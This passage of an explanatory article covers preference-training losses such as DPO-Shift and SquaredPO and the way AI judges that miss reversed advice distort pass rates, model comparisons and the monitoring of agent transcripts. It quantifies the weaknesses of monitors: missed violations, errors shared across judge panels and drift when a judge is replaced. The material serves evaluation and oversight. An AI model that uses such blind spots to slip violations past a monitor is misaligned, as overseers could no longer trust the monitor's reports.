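When f is 0.9, the probability of the preferred answer rises and that of the rejected answer still falls. At 0.8, both rise, so a model trained on the ibuprofen pair would also give the dangerous advice more often. The safe range for f is narrow when the answers are this similar.

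Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments. Lower values of f made preferred answers more likely but made the model worse at ranking them above rejected ones. On MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f at 0.9, and 6.12 with f at 0.5. Only 7 of 16 settings beat DPO for Llama, and only 3 of 16 did for Qwen 2 7B, so the gain in quality depends on finding a good setting. The effect on displacement was much clearer. With f at 0.95, the model's perplexity on preferred answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

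*DPO-Positive*, by Pal and colleagues, keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces the rejected answer's contribution to the update.

Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty. They replace it with a general penalty function f(t), where t is an answer's probability divided by its starting probability. (This f is unrelated to the number f in DPO-Shift.) For KL, f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. They prove that the DPO loss also fits a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the training data. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward, every best solution to that problem lowers the probability of the answers in the data to at most 37% of its starting value.

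A penalty that resists displacement must therefore have its minimum at t = 1 or above. The SquaredPO loss uses ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. In practice, this replaces DPO's constant β with β/t. If an answer's probability halves, its β doubles, which should pull the probability back up.

They trained Llama 3 8B to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those it wrote before training:

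| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, though it barely improved on the starting model. It reduced displacement but did not eliminate it. Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The condition on the penalty is necessary but may not be sufficient. SquaredPO performed about as well as DPO on general benchmarks after one pass.

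These experiments used ordinary preference data, so they don't show which loss would best train a model to give the ibuprofen warning and avoid its reversal. Anyone training a model to do this should track the probability of each version separately and sample what the model writes after training, because the gap between the two probabilities can grow even as both probabilities fall toward zero.

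## What missed reversals do to evaluations and monitoring

A judge that misses reversals also causes problems outside training, because developers use judges to report what share of a model's answers is acceptable and to monitor models in use.

### From misses to a pass rate

Let θ be the true share of good answers, a the chance that the judge passes a good answer, and b the chance that it passes a bad one. The judge's pass rate is then, on average,

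p = θa + (1 − θ)b.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers about drug combinations, and 50 of them reverse the correct advice. The judge misses half the reversals and wrongly rejects 5% of the good answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 902.5 | 47.5 | 950 |
| Reversed answers | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| All answers | 927.5 | 72.5 | 1,000 |

The reported pass rate is 92.75%, and the true rate is 95%. The judge passed half of the dangerous answers but rejected a larger number of good ones, so the model looks slightly worse than it is. If 91% of the answers were good, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the reported rate would be correct. An accurate pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge catches reversals.

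Measured differences between models shrink too. A second model that reverses 10% of its answers would get a pass rate of 90.5%, so a true gap of 5 points would measure as 2.25 points. Each measured gap is the true gap times Youden's J = a − b, which is 0.45 here. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often.

Monitoring is harder still, because violations are usually rarer. If 100 of 100,000 agent transcripts contain a violation, the same judge flags 50 of them along with 4,995 harmless transcripts. Reviewers would have to read about 100 flagged transcripts for each violation they found, and the judge would miss the other 50 violations.

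### Why high agreement can hide the problem

In the example with 1,000 answers, the judge gives the right verdict 92.75% of the time. A judge that passed every answer would be right 95% of the time but miss every reversal. Cohen's κ is 0.37 for the first judge and 0, the level of chance, for the second. Reporting the first judge's pass rate on good answers (95%) and its catch rate on reversed ones (50%) is clearer still.

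A random sample usually contains too few reversals to estimate how often the judge misses them. Among 200 answers graded by people, about ten would be reversals. If the judge missed five of those, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. They tested the judges on harmless edits and on small edits that should change the verdict. Some edits made the claim broader, for example by extending it from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, for example by removing "may". Three people checked the direction of each edit.

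The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They detected 44.5% of extensions to a new domain and 21.0% of removed hedges. These edits strengthen a claim without reversing it, and reversals may be easier to detect. The rates depend on a cut-off that the researchers chose to keep false reactions below 10%. Even so, a judge's consistency under harmless rewording did not indicate whether it would detect a change in meaning.

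Agreement with human labels can also mislead because a judge could score above chance on some test sets without using the meaning of the answers. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a and b are known, solving the formula for θ removes the distortion:

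θ = (p − b) / (a − b).

In the example, this gives (0.9275 − 0.5) / 0.45 = 0.95, the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and estimate a and b from a calibration set labeled by people. The share of bad answers can differ between the calibration set and the test set, as long as the judge's two rates are the same in both.

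Dividing by J also increases the noise. With 200 calibration answers, half of them good, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected pass rate a margin of error of about 10 points. Having people grade 200 of the model's answers directly would give a margin of 3 points. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grading with the same number of labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

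*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. The method uses a small set with human labels and a large set with only the judge's labels, and it keeps the error rates within bounds derived from the human labels. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Making separate estimates for different levels of judge confidence cut it by up to about 30%.

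Shen and colleagues also proved that using wrong fixed values for the error rates biases the estimate, and that more data does not remove this bias. When failures are rare, a mistake in the false rejection rate distorts the estimate more than an equal mistake in the miss rate. With the simple correction, assuming the judge wrongly rejects 4% of good answers instead of 5% raises the estimated failure rate in the example from 5% to 7.1%. Assuming it misses 49% of reversals instead of 50% lowers the estimate only to 4.9%.

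For reversals, however, the mistake in the miss rate may be large. Suppose the calibration set contains ordinary factual errors, of which the judge catches 80%, but it catches only 50% of reversals. Model A makes ordinary errors and model B makes reversals:

| | True failure rate | Judge's rejection rate | Failure rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 8.75% | 5.0% |
| Model B | 6% | 7.7% | 3.6% |

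Model B is worse but looks better, and the correction widens the false gap from about 1.1 points to 1.4.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind, though with exam questions instead of reversals. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma (J = 0.09) than for Qwen (J = 0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. A correction calibrated separately for each model put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

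Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. This helps only if the labeled answers include the errors that matter. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves error rates that vary with the type of answer to future work. Error rates may also change between versions of one model. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that applying error rates from an old version to a new one can make the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one.

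### Adding more judges

A majority vote among several judges reduces misses only for errors that most judges would catch. If each judge misses half of the reversals, a majority of independent judges also misses half. If each misses 60%, a majority of nine misses 73%. Rejecting an answer when any of three judges objects would cut misses from 50% to 12.5%, but raise false rejections from 5% to 14%. These figures assume that judges err independently, but real judges tend to make the same errors.

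Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap in nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth

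k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18. However many judges joined, a panel with this correlation could never be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

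The task is close to spotting a reversal, but when judges shared an error, they had often seen a contradiction where most people saw none. People also disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. The study is good evidence that judges from different companies share mistakes, but weaker evidence of how often they all miss the same reversal.

Asking one judge several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model on one benchmark. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

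### Replacing the judge

Developers who monitor a model for months will probably replace the judge at some point, and the new judge's scores can make it look as if the model has changed. If a new judge catches 80% of reversals instead of 50%, the pass rate in the example falls from 92.75% to 91.25%, even though the model's answers are the same.

Newer judges are not reliably stricter or better. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on three datasets and found that no release was significantly more accurate than the one before it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 may have been slightly stricter than Gemma 3.

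Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and switching to it from version 3.1 changed 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30%. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Its scores didn't reflect this information, much as some language models react to "not" without changing their answer. On code reviews, the same version did separate good work from bad.

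Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items from the user's own field:

- If most scores fall on one value, don't use the judge.
- If the ranking changes by more than it does between two runs of the same judge, grade all the old answers again.
- If only the average moves, adjust the scale.

The thresholds were set after most of the data had been seen, but the rule also correctly diagnosed two later pairs of commercial models. Such a test needs items of known quality. As *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) points out, a leaderboard that relies entirely on judges has nothing to check them against when they drift.

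### How far to trust a single verdict

A judge's error rates don't identify which of its verdicts are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk of each panel verdict without human labels. Their score, SCUR, rises when the panel as a whole is undecided, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers predict, and when verdicts change with the order of the answers or the wording of the rubric. The table shows how often the panel's majority was wrong.

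| Benchmark | All verdicts | Safest half, best simpler method | Safest half, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |

Sending the riskier half to people would therefore catch most of the errors on HaluEval and MMLU but miss many on the other three. Ba and colleagues report that SCUR is better than simpler methods at finding errors on which the judges agree. Those errors are still the hardest to find, because a reversal that every judge confidently accepts, in either order and under every rubric, produces none of the warning signs.

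### Judges in healthcare

Medical researchers have adopted AI judges quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. In the 13 studies compared on raw agreement, judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. κ ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies that reported it.

Some individual results are less reassuring. One judge, which assessed educator dialogues and discharge summaries, agreed with human experts 80% of the time, but its κ was only 0.59 because one category was very common. Another agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its κ was 0.78 for unaltered concepts and 0.24 for altered ones. The last result is the most relevant to reversals because a judge validated only on unaltered material would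 have looked dependable.

Li and colleagues also warn that a judge may have the same knowledge gaps as other models from its family. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies they reviewed, and only six studies let the judge retrieve outside evidence such as guidelines or patient records. They recommend using judges for routine assessment and passing uncertain or high-stakes cases to clinicians.

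### What a user can check

Anyone who relies on a judge can test it on reversals of their own answers. A reasonable start is 100 answers and a reversed version of each, all checked by an expert. Half of the edits should add a negation and half should remove one, and some should be coherent reversals. The judge should grade them with the same prompt and pass mark as in normal use. If it passes none of the 100 reversals, its true miss rate on such edits is probably below about 3%. It may miss a larger share of the errors that models make on their own.

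The test also needs paraphrase controls. Chen and colleagues report how often a judge reacts to meaningful edits only alongside how often it reacts to harmless ones, since a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would otherwise look perfect. Where a correct answer or source document exists, the test is worth running with and without it, because a reference made a large difference in several of the earlier studies.

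The measured rates also show how uncertain a reported result is. Suppose a judge passes 92.75% of answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. The true failure rate is 3% if the judge catches 80% of bad answers, 5% if it catches half, and 9% if it catches 30%. If the user doesn't know which kinds of error the model makes, it is better to report that range than a single corrected figure. The test must be rerun whenever the judge or its prompt changes.

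Human reviewers should see scores near the pass mark, comparisons that change with the order of the answers, and verdicts on which judges disagree, as well as a random sample of clear passes. In the invented medical example, a review of borderline scores would have found none of the reversed answers, because they all still scored well above the pass mark. In the example with 1,000 answers, 2.7% of the passes are reversals, so a random sample of 100 passes has about a 93% chance of including at least one reversal.
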